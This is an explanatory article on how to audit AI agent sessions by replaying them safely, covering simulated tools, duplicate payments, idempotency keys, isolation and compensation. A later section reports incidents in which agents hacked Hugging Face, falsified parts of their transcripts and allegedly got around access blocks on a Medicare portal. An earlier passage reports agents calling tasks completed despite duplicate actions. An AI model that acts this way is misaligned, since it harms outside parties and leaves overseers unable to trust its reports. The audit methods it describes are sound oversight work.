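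In a second check, GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools, and its rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is better evidence for OpenAI's purpose than the realism test, because the forecasts are also about rates. It is less helpful to an auditor with a single disputed session, because a simulator that is sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict may still give the right total across many thousands of sessions while being wrong about that one.

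OpenAI has continued to use the approach. In September 2026, it reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why a realistic response can be wrong

Suppose the model requests an $80 refund in the re-run and the simulator returns "Refund of $80.00 issued," which is how the payment service would word a successful refund. The real service might have refused the request because the customer's bank had already opened a dispute over the payment. A judge couldn't detect this mistake from the response alone.

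This gap appears in MirrorAPI's tests. On successful calls to new services, a judging model rated how well each response fitted the documentation and the request. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 7.67 out of 10 and MirrorAPI scored 6.86. Yet MirrorAPI's responses were closer to the services' real responses, with a BLEU score of 35.6 against 19.2 for o1-preview.

*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) measured correctness more directly. Programmers often build a large application from small services that call one another, and MIRAGE uses a language model to stand in for one of these services during testing. In one demonstration shop, the payment service declines charges above $100. If the recording contains only approvals, a replay tool approves a $100.01 charge that the real service would decline.

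Zhang ran 110 scenarios and counted one as correct only if its responses had the right status codes, structure and values, such as "declined".

| Source of the responses | Correct scenarios |
|---|---|
| Model with the service's source code | 93% |
| Model without the source code | 18% |
| Replay of recorded responses | At most 1% |

The figure for replay is so low because the scenarios concentrated on errors and unusual cases missing from the recordings, so it is not evidence against replay when the recording holds the right response. Giving the model without source code one example response raised the share of scenarios where its response had the right structure from 33% to 77%. Using a stronger model helped only slightly. An auditor may therefore gain more by asking the payment company for its refund rules than by switching to a better simulator.

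The simulator also needs the data that the real system held at the time. *MCP-Persona* (2026) points out that a simulated tool can fail just because it lacks a user account that existed in the real system, so the researchers reconstruct the earlier data from the real session before they compare the simulated tool with the real one. For the refund session, the simulator would need the order, the payment and any earlier refunds as they stood at step 4.

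A simulated response can also make later recordings wrong. For example, after a simulated refund of $80, the agent may look up the order again. The recorded response is "refunded $120", which was true in the original session but contradicts the simulated refund. From then on, any response that depends on the refund has to come from the simulator or from a restored copy of the data.

### Testing the simulator on known responses

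The auditor can estimate how far to trust a simulator by hiding some recorded responses and having the simulator produce them. The simulator must not have access to the hidden responses through its other aids, or it will copy them.

A single similarity score would hide important errors. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) includes a rubric that scores format, facts and consistency with earlier steps separately. If the real policy page gives a limit of $80 and the simulated one gives $100, the response may pass on format and consistency but fails on facts, and the refund depends on the facts. Where possible, an ordinary program should check amounts, identifiers and error codes, because a check by another language model may share the simulator's mistakes. *EnvSimBench* (2026) uses answers verified by a program for this reason.

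The test will probably make the simulator look better than it is, because the hidden calls are ones the agent made in the original session, often with similar calls nearby, whereas a miss is a call that the recording does not contain. MirrorAPI's drop from at least 74 to 36 on new services shows how large the difference can be.

Simulated responses can also affect the judgement of a whole run. *Gecko* (2026) tested a model that judges whether an agent has completed its task. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. It recognised 87.5% of failures with both. An auditor who relies on such a judge should measure its errors separately for runs with simulated tools.

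### Labelling simulated steps

When a re-run uses a simulator, the labels "recorded", "simulated" and "live" belong in the log. They must not appear in the text that the model reads, because they would reveal the simulation.

| Label | Source of the response |
|---|---|
| Recorded | The original session, for a matching request |
| Adapted | A recorded response that the simulator changed to fit a similar request |
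| Recomputed | A real command or query on a restored copy of the files or data |
| Live | A real service at the time of the re-run |
| Simulated | A program or model, with no recorded response to this request |

For adapted and simulated responses, the auditor should also keep the request, the simulator's model and instructions, and the material it used. This applies to simulated replies from the customer as well as from a payment service.

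The replayer should check the "recorded" label against the stored responses instead of relying on the simulator to report what it did. *Firefly* (2026), a system that generates practice tasks for agents, has a model choose between returning a stored response, writing a new one and rejecting the call. In a byte-by-byte comparison, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. An audit should report the percentage of exact copies in its own re-runs.

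The replay bundle's dependency graph shows which later steps to mark. Let d(v) be 1 if event v depends on a simulated response and 0 if it does not:

d(v) = 1 if v is adapted or simulated, or if d(u) = 1 for any link from u to v

The model's prompt normally includes all earlier results, so every model output after the first simulated response has d = 1. A policy lookup that was already under way when the simulator responded can still have d = 0.

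In the earlier invented example of 50 re-runs, the model requested $120 in 31 runs and $80 in 15, and the other four stopped at a reworded lookup. All 46 refund requests came before any simulation, so the figure of 67% for $120 rests on recorded responses alone. Suppose the auditor now simulates the four missing lookups and the model requests $120 in three of those runs. The combined figure is 34 of 50, or 68%, but the auditor should report it separately from the 67%. The auditor should also work out how much the simulator could have changed the result. The figure would be 62% if none of the four runs had led to $120 and 70% if all four had, so the model would have requested $120 in most of the runs whatever the simulator returned.

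In the 15 runs where the agent requested $80, it had seen only recorded responses when it made the request, but what it did next depends on the simulated response. The auditor can try several responses in each run, such as an approval, a refusal and a timeout. If the agent tells the customer about the $80 limit after all of them, the finding does not depend on guessing the service's response correctly. If it does so only after an approval, the auditor should include that condition in the finding: "After a simulated approval, the agent told the customer about the limit in 12 of 15 runs."

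## Keeping a re-run from repeating payments and messages

A re-run that can still reach the payment service may issue a real refund instead of a simulated one. Engineers faced this risk long before AI agents, because they often restart crashed programs from an earlier point.

### The output commit problem

A program that runs for days may save a checkpoint, a copy of its current state, every few minutes. If it crashes, the operator restores the latest checkpoint and loses only a few minutes of work. But restoring a checkpoint reverses only what happened inside the program. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues give two examples in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*: a printer can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed.

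Before a program sends any output to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem and credit it to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini.

An agent can run into the problem without any audit. Suppose the refund agent's scaffold saves a checkpoint after each completed step:

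1. The agent reads the refund policy, and the scaffold saves a checkpoint.
2. The model requests a refund of $120, and the scaffold sends the request.
3. The payment service moves the money and replies.
4. The machine crashes before the scaffold saves the reply.
5. The scaffold restores the checkpoint, in which nothing mentions a refund.
6. The model requests the refund again, and the customer has now received $240.

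An auditor who starts a prefix replay from that checkpoint recreates the same situation without a crash.

Saving more often can't rule out a repeated payment, because a crash can always happen between the payment and the save. Saving the refund as done before sending it can leave a record of a payment that may never have happened. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running agents, saves the intention to make a request, sends the request, and then saves the result. If a crash leaves an intention without a result, the system marks the outcome as unknown and does not send the request again. It never treats a timeout or a missing reply as evidence that nothing happened. An auditor whose recording ends with an unanswered refund request should also treat the outcome as unknown and check with the payment service whether the refund went through.

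*Cordon* (2026) instead holds back outside actions until it has checked the agent's work against the user's intent, the agent's authority and company policy. Once it releases an action, it can only audit the action or compensate for it with a new one.

### Idempotency keys

The usual protection against a repeated payment is an idempotency key, such as the "rf-5c19" in the recorded refund request. The service stores the key with the result of the request and returns that result if the key arrives again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests agents on a simulated billing service that follows the rules of the payment company Stripe. This service returns the original charge when a key is repeated with the same details, and an error if the details have changed.

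It is less safe to check for a refund before sending another. Suppose a request times out, the agent looks up the order, finds no refund and tries again. The first request may still be on its way. Li proves that checking alone cannot rule this out:

1. Let the request time out at time t₀. In case A the request was lost. In case B the service will carry it out δ seconds later.
2. Let λ be the delay before a completed refund appears in a lookup. Let T be the time within which the agent always completes the task in case A.
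3. In case A, the agent can complete the task only by sending a second request, at t₀ + T at the latest.
4. If δ > T + λ, every lookup until then gives the same answer in both cases. The agent therefore sends the second request in case B too, and the customer gets two refunds.

If the agent reuses the key, the delayed request and the repeat both carry it, so the service acts only once.

Li tested nine models on six simulated services, in 25,930 runs. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%. Offering a key for every action that was unsafe to repeat cut the overall rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. Automatic retries by the software around the model reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once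 from 72% to 50%, because they turned lost replies into duplicates before the model received any error. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent ended by reporting the task as completed, so the agents' own reports were little help in finding duplicates.

Keys also expire. The tools in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) return a stored result only if the repeated call comes within a set period, 24 hours by default. An auditor who re-ran a month-old session against a service like this could trigger a new payment even with the original key.

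An idempotency key also doesn't show what happened to the first request. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed and restarted an agent system at chosen moments. With every safeguard on, including keys, the system repeated none of 200 actions, compared with 117 of 200 in each of three simpler versions. Xu then kept the keys but turned off the step that checks the outcome with the outside service. Nothing ran twice, but the system could not establish the outcome in any of 100 crashes that came after the action. Xu reused stored model outputs throughout, so a restarted run always sent the same request, but a model that generates its request again may send a different one.

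### When a restored model writes a new key

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring an agent from a checkpoint can repeat a payment. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The model generates a random reference for the transfer, and the bank uses this reference to recognise repeated requests. The bank makes the transfer, but the agent then crashes and its software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. When the model requests the transfer again, it generates a different reference, so the bank treats the request as new and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Both transfers look normal in the bank's records.

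The researchers tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that were restored to an earlier point, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. This supports the claim that the restore caused the duplicates, although a run without one would be unlikely to include a second payment anyway. The test used only one model and one simulated bank, so it can't show how common the problem is.

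In Li's tests, by contrast, models rarely changed a key. When every action accepted a key and the original request was delayed, agents that retried reused their first key 432 times and wrote a new one twice. Only the two new keys led to duplicates. Li's agents probably reused keys because they still had the first request in their conversation and could copy the key, whereas the restored agents had lost it.

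The remedy is to stop relying on the model for the key. Li recommends that the scaffold keep one key for each intended action and substitute it for any other key the model supplies on a retry. *Agent-First Tool API* computes the key from chosen fields of the request. If those fields were the order number and the amount, every request to refund $120 on order A-1047 would have the same key.

Even this would not make an audit safe, because keys only prevent repeats of the same action, and the auditor is testing whether the model would act differently. If the model requests an $80 refund in the re-run, the computed key is different, and the payment service treats the request as a new refund.

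Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, the software packages that developers use to build scaffolds. They list at least 45 reported problems with side effects, including duplicate emails in CrewAI and duplicate charges in n8n. None of the 12 ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The number of reports depends partly on how many people use each framework, so these counts are a poor basis for ranking the frameworks.

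The proposed tool, ACRFence, would log every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details that normally change, such as references and times. If the intent was the same, ACRFence would return the stored response without running the tool. If the amount or recipient had changed, it would block the call, show the earlier entry and require an explicit new branch before continuing.

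Zheng and colleagues did not implement ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the second model would misjudge a call. An auditor also needs a stricter rule for new branches, because a second refund made in a declared branch is deliberate but still reaches the customer if the branch uses the real payment service.

### What five frameworks repeat

Frameworks can also repeat actions even when the model's output doesn't change. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) replaced the model with simple functions that always did the same thing. It interrupted or crashed each run and then resumed it, while a counter outside the framework recorded every side effect.

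| Framework | What its documentation states | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Restoring a checkpoint does not repeat completed work | Repeated completed work |
| LangGraph | Completed steps do not run again | Kept this promise after a pause for human approval, but repeated completed work after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Work before a wait for outside input may run again, so users must make it safe to repeat | Repeated that work, as documented; another way of pausing did not repeat it |
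| pydantic-graph | A saved run can resume | Refused to resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so it repeated nothing but could not finish |
| AutoGen AgentChat | The user saves the state and loads it again | Repeated nothing when Khan loaded the same state twice |

No two frameworks behaved alike. Nine of the ten pairs gave different results on at least one test run on both. The evidence is weaker for the tenth pair, AutoGen and LlamaIndex Workflows, which agreed on every shared test and differed only in the ways they offer to resume a run.

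CrewAI's repeated action would be hard to spot in an audit. CrewAI rebuilt its internal state from the beginning, so its own total was correct even though the first action had happened twice. If that action had been a card charge, only the payment company's records would have shown the second charge.

LangGraph has a fault that could mislead an auditor who changes a recorded answer. Suppose a supervisor approved the $120 refund, and the auditor returns to that point and enters a refusal to see what the agent would have done. In Khan's tests, LangGraph stored the changed answer but acted on the original one. When Khan repeated the test with two Claude models running the agent, the tool ran again with the original value in all 80 runs. The auditor could trigger a second refund and wrongly conclude that the agent ignores refusals.

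Re-runs can also interfere with one another. When two processes resumed the same LangGraph approval at almost the same time, the approved action happened twice in each of ten trials. With sixteen processes, it happened sixteen times. An auditor who starts many re-runs in parallel should give each its own copy of the saved state.

Khan tested versions from July 2026 and found that some LangGraph faults appeared in one release and were gone by a later one. The results are therefore not a lasting guide to which framework is safe, which is a reason to test the exact version the operator used.

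### Durable execution

Some companies use durable-execution engines, such as Temporal and DBOS, for programs that have to survive crashes. The engine saves the result of each completed step. After a crash, it reruns the code but supplies the saved results for those steps, as in a prefix replay, and then runs the remaining steps live. Khan killed a DBOS program after it saved the result of its first step. A new process finished the work, and the outside counter showed that the first step's action had happened only once. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as the ordinary checkpoint method to respond to a human's decision.

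The engine still can't save a payment's result at the same instant another company makes the payment. According to Khan, Temporal may run an outside action more than once, and the programmer has to supply an idempotency key. An operator can reduce the risk of a repeat by saving the model's output as a separate step before sending a refund. A restart then reuses the original request, including its key.

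This helps the operator finish an interrupted session, but it gives an auditor less protection. If the auditor branches off before step 4, the new branch has no saved result for the refund, so the engine carries it out. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the same limit, which lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint. The system restores the steps before the checkpoint from a log, so their outside calls do not happen again. Later steps run live, and the system can restore files but can't undo calls to outside services.

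### Isolating the re-run

An auditor should not rely on the agent's own software to prevent repeats. In the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. It is safer to cut the re-run off from the real services, in five steps.

The auditor lists every tool the agent can call, including those it did not use in the original session, and classifies each by its effect.

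| Tool in the refund session | Class | Source of responses in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket, order, policy or customer's reply | Read-only | The recording, or a restored copy of the data |
| Close the ticket | Reversible, if it notifies nobody | The recording, or a test copy of the ticket system |
| Issue a refund | Irreversible | The recording only |
| Send an email | Irreversible | The recording only |

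A tool's name can be misleading. Closing a ticket is easy to reverse, but many ticket systems then email the customer, and the email can't be unsent. The Model Context Protocol lets developers label tools as read-only, idempotent or destructive, but Li points out that the labels are only advisory. Even a correctly labelled idempotent tool may do harm the first time a re-run calls it, because "idempotent" means only that repeating a call has no further effect. The auditor should treat any tool whose effects are uncertain as irreversible, including a shell that can run arbitrary commands.

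**2. Remove live credentials.** The auditor replaces "payments-2" and every other working credential with a dummy value, including any copies in configuration files, saved browser logins or the agent's restored working files. The payment service will then reject any request that reaches it. A recorded-response re-run needs only one live credential, for the model provider, and it should give access to nothing else.

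**3. Block outgoing traffic.** The agent's machine should be able to reach only the replayer and the model provider. The auditor also has to switch off any tools that the provider runs on its own servers, because the block does not affect them. The block should be in place before the auditor restores the saved state, because that state may include unsent emails that a background program could send as soon as it starts. The auditor can test the block by sending a harmless request from the agent's machine to a server they control. The request should fail.

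**4. The replayer answers irreversible calls only from the recording.** It returns a stored response only if the new call matches the recorded one in every detail that determines its effect, such as the amount, currency and recipient. It can use each stored response for only one action.

If an irreversible call has no match in the recording, the replayer logs the request and ends the run from outside the scaffold. Any separate run that uses a simulated response needs the same isolation.

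An auditor sometimes has to run an irreversible tool, as when Chawla and Koul tested a repaired refund tool. The auditor should then connect that one tool to a test account, with a credential that can't move real money, and keep every other restriction in place.

### Steps 4 and 5 of the refund session

Suppose the auditor re-runs the refund session with the model answering afresh. The first three steps match the recording, and the model reaches the refund. What the replayer does depends on the request:

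| Request at step 4 | Replayer's action |
|---|---|
| $120 on order A-1047, with a new key | Returns the recorded success message for refund RE-881 |
| The same request again, with the same key | Treats it as a retry and returns the same message |
| Another $120 on the same order, with a different key | Stops, because the recording contains only one refund |
| $80 on order A-1047 | Stops and logs the request |

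In the first case, the model reads "Refund of $120.00 issued" and continues, though no request has left the machine. The new key does not cause a miss, because the replayer has already replaced it with a label. In the last case, the auditor learns that the model can choose $80, and the customer's account is unchanged.

The email at step 5 needs a different rule, because the model will almost certainly word it differently each time. If the replayer required identical text, nearly every run would stop there. The mail service's recorded response probably confirms only that it accepted the message, which does not depend on the wording. The auditor can therefore set the replayer in advance to match the recipient and any attachments, return the recorded confirmation, and save the new text without sending it.

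That rule is too loose if the new email makes a different promise, such as a further $40 credit. In that case, the replayer should treat the email as a miss. If the audit concerns only the $120, the auditor can avoid this problem by ending every run once the model has written the email, because the model has already chosen the amount at step 4.

After the last run, the auditor should get a fresh list of refunds from the payment service and a fresh log from the mail provider. The order should still have one refund, RE-881, and the customer should have received no new email.

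## What a re-run cannot show once an action has reached others

Isolation protects the customer from a second refund, but it also means nobody outside the machine reacts to what the agent does in the re-run. Suppose the auditor lets a re-run continue past the refund with a simulated approval. The agent refunds $80 at step 4 and sends an email explaining the limit. At step 6 it checks for a reply, but the only recorded reply is "Thanks, $120 more than covers it," which the customer wrote after receiving $120 and a different email. If the replayer returns it anyway, the agent may correct the customer, apologise or send another $40, but the auditor could not learn from this what the agent would do with a real customer who had received $80.

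Recorded car journeys raise the same problem. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes a method for predicting what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had braked earlier, a question that comes up in incident analysis and safety audits. The method changes the car's own view and leaves the recorded traffic as it was. This is reasonable for about a second, because other drivers need about that long to notice and react. In the refund session, the equivalent period ends as soon as the payment service updates the order or the customer opens the email.

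### Which recorded responses still count

A recorded response remains usable after a changed action only if the change could not have affected it.

| Recorded response | Usable after a refund of $80 instead of $120? |
|---|---|
| Text of the refund policy | Yes, because one refund does not change the policy |
| Order date and price | Yes |
| Order status, "refunded $120" | No |
| Mail service's confirmation | Yes, if it shows only that the service accepted a message to this address |
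| Customer's reply | No |
| Confirmation that the ticket closed | Only if the agent would still have closed it |

For longer sessions, the auditor can trace these effects through the replay bundle's dependency graph, as when marking the steps that depend on a simulated response. But the graph has only the links inside the agent. The link from the email to the reply runs through the customer, so the scaffold could not record it. The auditor can add the missing links in four steps:

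1. List what each tool call reads and what it changes outside the agent. The refund changes the order's status and the customer's bank balance, and the email changes what the customer knows.
2. Draw a link from each change to every later call that reads the same thing.
3. Link every message or payment that reaches a person to everything that person does afterwards, including replies, complaints and bank disputes.
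4. Start at the changed action and follow the links forwards. Set aside every recorded response along the way.

This method is deliberately cautious. The customer might have sent the same reply after an $80 refund, but the recording cannot show whether they would have. The method can still miss a link that nobody listed, such as a fraud system that restricts accounts after large refunds.

Changing part of a recorded run and replaying the rest as it was assumes that the later actions and observations would have stayed the same. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) relies on this assumption when it replays old trajectories under altered rules to estimate how much each part of an agent contributes. The paper acknowledges the assumption and that, in practice, an unchecked error could send the agent down another path.

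### Three questions about one refund

An audit of the $120 refund may have to establish why the agent decided to send it, whether it took effect, and what would have happened otherwise.

The recording is most useful for explaining why the model requested the refund. Later reactions don't change what the model received before that request, so the auditor can re-run the session up to that point as often as necessary. To establish whether the money moved, the auditor needs the payment service's own records, because the recording holds only the response that the agent received.

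If an auditor changes a recorded action, the recording can show what would have happened only up to the first response that the change could have affected. To go further, the auditor needs an environment that can be restored to an earlier state. *ReplayRCA* (2026) can replace an action and let the agent continue because its test environment is deterministic and stores its whole state as data. Before changing anything, it repeats the recorded actions and checks that every observation matches byte for byte. This rarely works outside a test because, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, an operator can only partly return the outside world to an earlier point. For example, the operator cannot erase the customer's memory of the first email.

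The evidence for these questions can come from different places, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer that might have been affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a day after an alert from an internal monitoring tool. The breach was therefore public before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents.

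Investigators used the agents' transcripts to work out what had happened in their sessions. Redwood Research found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. METR (2026) quoted the agents' written reasoning to illustrate how a typical agent came to join the attack. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) for quoting almost none of the agents' reasoning, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge why the agents acted as they did.

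Without the logs, even what an agent did can remain in dispute. The Australian government said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got around repeated blocks to reach non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may have needed no workaround. At that point neither side had released the agent's activity logs, which alone could show whether the agent used that address.

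### Compensation and the saga pattern

Once an action has reached someone else, the operator usually has to offset it with a new action, called a compensation. The saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced for databases in 1987, organises compensations for a job with many steps. Each step T has its own compensation C. If step j fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

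T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Tⱼ fails, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to teams of agents. In its example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the second hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the first hotel and the flight. SagaLLM keeps a graph of which bookings depend on which, so it can work out which ones a failure affects. The cancellations may carry fees, so the traveller can lose money as well as the trip.

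Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems in March 2025. In one, friends were driving to a wedding when an accident tripled travel times near the airport. Without SagaLLM, DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which one friend left for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM prevents this kind of error by keeping completed actions in a log that later planning cannot alter. The tests involved only schedules, so they show the value of an accurate history but not how well compensation works with real payments.

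*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles recovery instead of leaving it to the agent. RAC logs each tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault is temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If that also fails, RAC compensates for every completed call in reverse order. It finds each compensating action in the developer's settings or the tool's description, or by asking a language model. It then adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context.

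The hardest test asked an agent to book flights for three people, with the third booking rigged to fail. The agent then had to cancel the other two. Each system had three attempts:

| System | Successes with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successes with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ordinary agent with recovery instructions | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

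Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it. But the results show that a more capable model did not make compensation reliable. In an extra test without limits on tokens or planning rounds, SagaLLM replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

When RAC cannot find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless tools, such as one that prints text, would not cause errors. But the rule also applies to sending an email, which no tool can undo. In the refund session, RAC could therefore cancel the refund, skip the email and report a complete rollback while the customer still had a message promising $120. An auditor should look in such a report for any tools that had no compensation.

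### Why a correction does not restore the past

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have saved that state in full. Whoever is undoing the action must be able to write the saved state back without another person's help. Nobody outside must have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the shop discovers the mistake, charges the customer $40 and apologises. The customer has now received $80 in total, the amount the policy allows. But the shop may have needed the customer's permission for the charge, and the customer had already seen the $120 and perhaps spent it. The histories also differ:

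- **Corrected session:** refund of $120, email, reply, ticket closed, charge of $40, apology.
- **Session that followed the policy:** refund of $80, a different email, and a reply that nobody knows.

The same is true if the agent refunds too little and the shop later sends the rest, because the customer still had to wait and may have opened a dispute with the bank in the meantime. The auditor should therefore list a correction as a separate event linked to the original mistake. A report that listed only the net refund of $80 would hide the fact that the agent made a mistake.

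Restoring a saved copy can cause new damage even when the operator controls the data. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later legitimate edit, and then undid the agent's work by restoring the old file. This erased the later edit in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved the later edit in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits changed the same line, and the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In the refund session, restoring the order record from before step 4 could delete an address that the customer had added since.

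It is also hard to agree on what counts as reversible. Sufi reviewed draft ratings for 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. The reviewed ratings matched the draft for 75 tools and listed another 67 as harder to undo than the draft had.

### Undoing actions or holding them back

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to build undo into agents with *GoEx*. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so an agent could act first if the user could reverse the result or limit the damage. *Cordon* instead delays outside actions until it has checked the whole task.

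| Method | What it covers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| GoEx: opposite action | Calls that have an opposite, such as creating and deleting a record | The model may choose the wrong opposite |
| GoEx: saved versions | Files and databases under the user's control | Storage and speed; other database users may have to wait |
| GoEx: damage confinement | Actions with no undo, such as sending email | The agent loses abilities, for example by being able to read email but not send it |
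| Cordon: held effects | Outside actions that pass through its controls | Delay, approvals, and no real response until release |

Patil and colleagues cite deleting a sent Slack message as an example of undoing an action. Waghmare and Sufi would disagree if the message went to outsiders, because the recipients may have read it. GoEx can first test a reversing action in an isolated copy, but that test compares only data and cannot show what people have learned.

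Cordon makes changes to local files in a separate copy and holds outside actions in an outbox. If the check fails, it discards both. Its developers tested it on 45 workflows in which the harm became clear only from several steps together, such as reading a secret, summarising it and sending the summary. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows were built around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so it could stop a smaller share of other mistakes. Average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved every request, but fell to 23.6 seconds when risky requests were rejected, because those tasks ended early.

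Cordon could have caught the $120 refund if someone had given it the $80 limit as a rule. It could also have held the email, but not for the whole session, because the customer cannot reply to an email still in the outbox. The outbox would still help an auditor, because it records what the agent tried to do separately from what Cordon released.

### Could a simulated customer reply instead?

The auditor could give the new email to a language model and ask it to answer as the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this idea on 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks. They compared 451 people playing the customer with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most general-purpose models were easier customers, and the agent's success rate with them went as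 high as 77.8%.

The simulated customers gave more information at once than people did and were less likely to accuse the agent. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. These differences matter in the refund session, where the auditor wants to know whether a customer who expected more than $80 would object. More capable models were not consistently more realistic. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some features improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

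The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulators were least representative of speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

As with simulated tools, the auditor should test simulated replies against real ones before relying on them. The real replies should be hidden from the simulator and come from conversations that were not used to build it. For this audit, the best conversations would be earlier tickets in which customers asked for more than the policy allowed. The auditor could compare how often real and simulated customers accepted, argued or went to their bank. The test should cover the languages and kinds of customer that the shop serves.

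Those tickets may be more useful than the simulator. If 30 of 100 customers objected to a capped refund, the auditor has direct evidence of how the shop's customers tend to react. A simulator that matched this rate could help test how the agent handles an objection. But neither the tickets nor the simulator can show what this particular customer would have written. Asking the customer now would not settle it either, because they have already received $120.

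## Comparing a re-run with the original session

A re-run of the refund session will rarely match the original word for word. When Yagubyan's agents repeated a task, fewer than 5% of their final replies matched exactly, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order. The auditor therefore has to decide which differences matter before counting how many runs agree.

### Five levels of comparison

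Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* presents DFAH, a framework for comparing repeated runs at several levels. Applied to the refund session, they look like this:

| Level | What the auditor compares | A difference it reveals | A difference it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Whether the agent refunded, refused or asked a person | A refusal | A refund by an agent that never read the policy |
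| Set of tools | Which tools the agent called | No policy lookup | Two refunds instead of one |
| Order of tools | Tool names in order, including repeats | A refund before the policy lookup | $80 instead of $120 |
| Arguments | The above, plus the details of each request | $80 instead of $120 | A policy page with a different limit |
| Results | The above, plus each response | A policy page with a different limit | Text that the scaffold cut before the model read it |

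The audit concerns the refund amount, but a $120 refund and an $80 refund look the same at the first three levels. The results level matters most in a live re-run, because the same request can get a different response.

Two runs that match on arguments must also call the same tools in the same order. The final decision is a separate comparison, because an agent can make identical calls and then decide differently.

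To compare arguments, the auditor must first pair the calls in the two runs. If the agent looks up the order twice in a re-run, a program that compares the runs step by step will report most of the later calls as changed. Yagubyan's argument score has this weakness. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric instead pairs tool calls with the same name and arguments, then pairs the remaining calls to each tool in order, so the extra lookup appears as one added call. NovaFabric also uses separate codes for runs that differ and runs it could not compare, so that auditors don't mistake a damaged recording for a change in behaviour.

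### Agreement and unanimity

Let R₀ be the original session and R₁ to Rₙ the re-runs. Let φ pick out whatever the auditor is comparing, such as the refund amount. Three measures are in use:

- Agreement with the original: A = (number of re-runs with φ(Rᵢ) = φ(R₀)) / n
- Share of the most common result: M = maxᵥ (number of re-runs with φ(Rᵢ) = v) / n
- Unanimity: U = 1 if φ(R₁) = φ(R₂) = … = φ(Rₙ), and 0 otherwise

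In the earlier invented example, 46 re-runs reached the refund, and the model requested $120 in 31 of them and $80 in 15. A and M are both 67%, and U is 0. If the model had instead requested $120 in 15 re-runs and $80 in 31, M would still be 67%, but A would fall to 33%. In that case, an auditor who reported only M would miss that the original session was unusual.

Studies of many cases average U across them, so a unanimity of 84% means that all runs agreed in 84% of cases. This figure depends heavily on the number of runs. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that returns its usual answer with probability 0.9 and one other answer with probability 0.1. The probability that k independent runs all agree is

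0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

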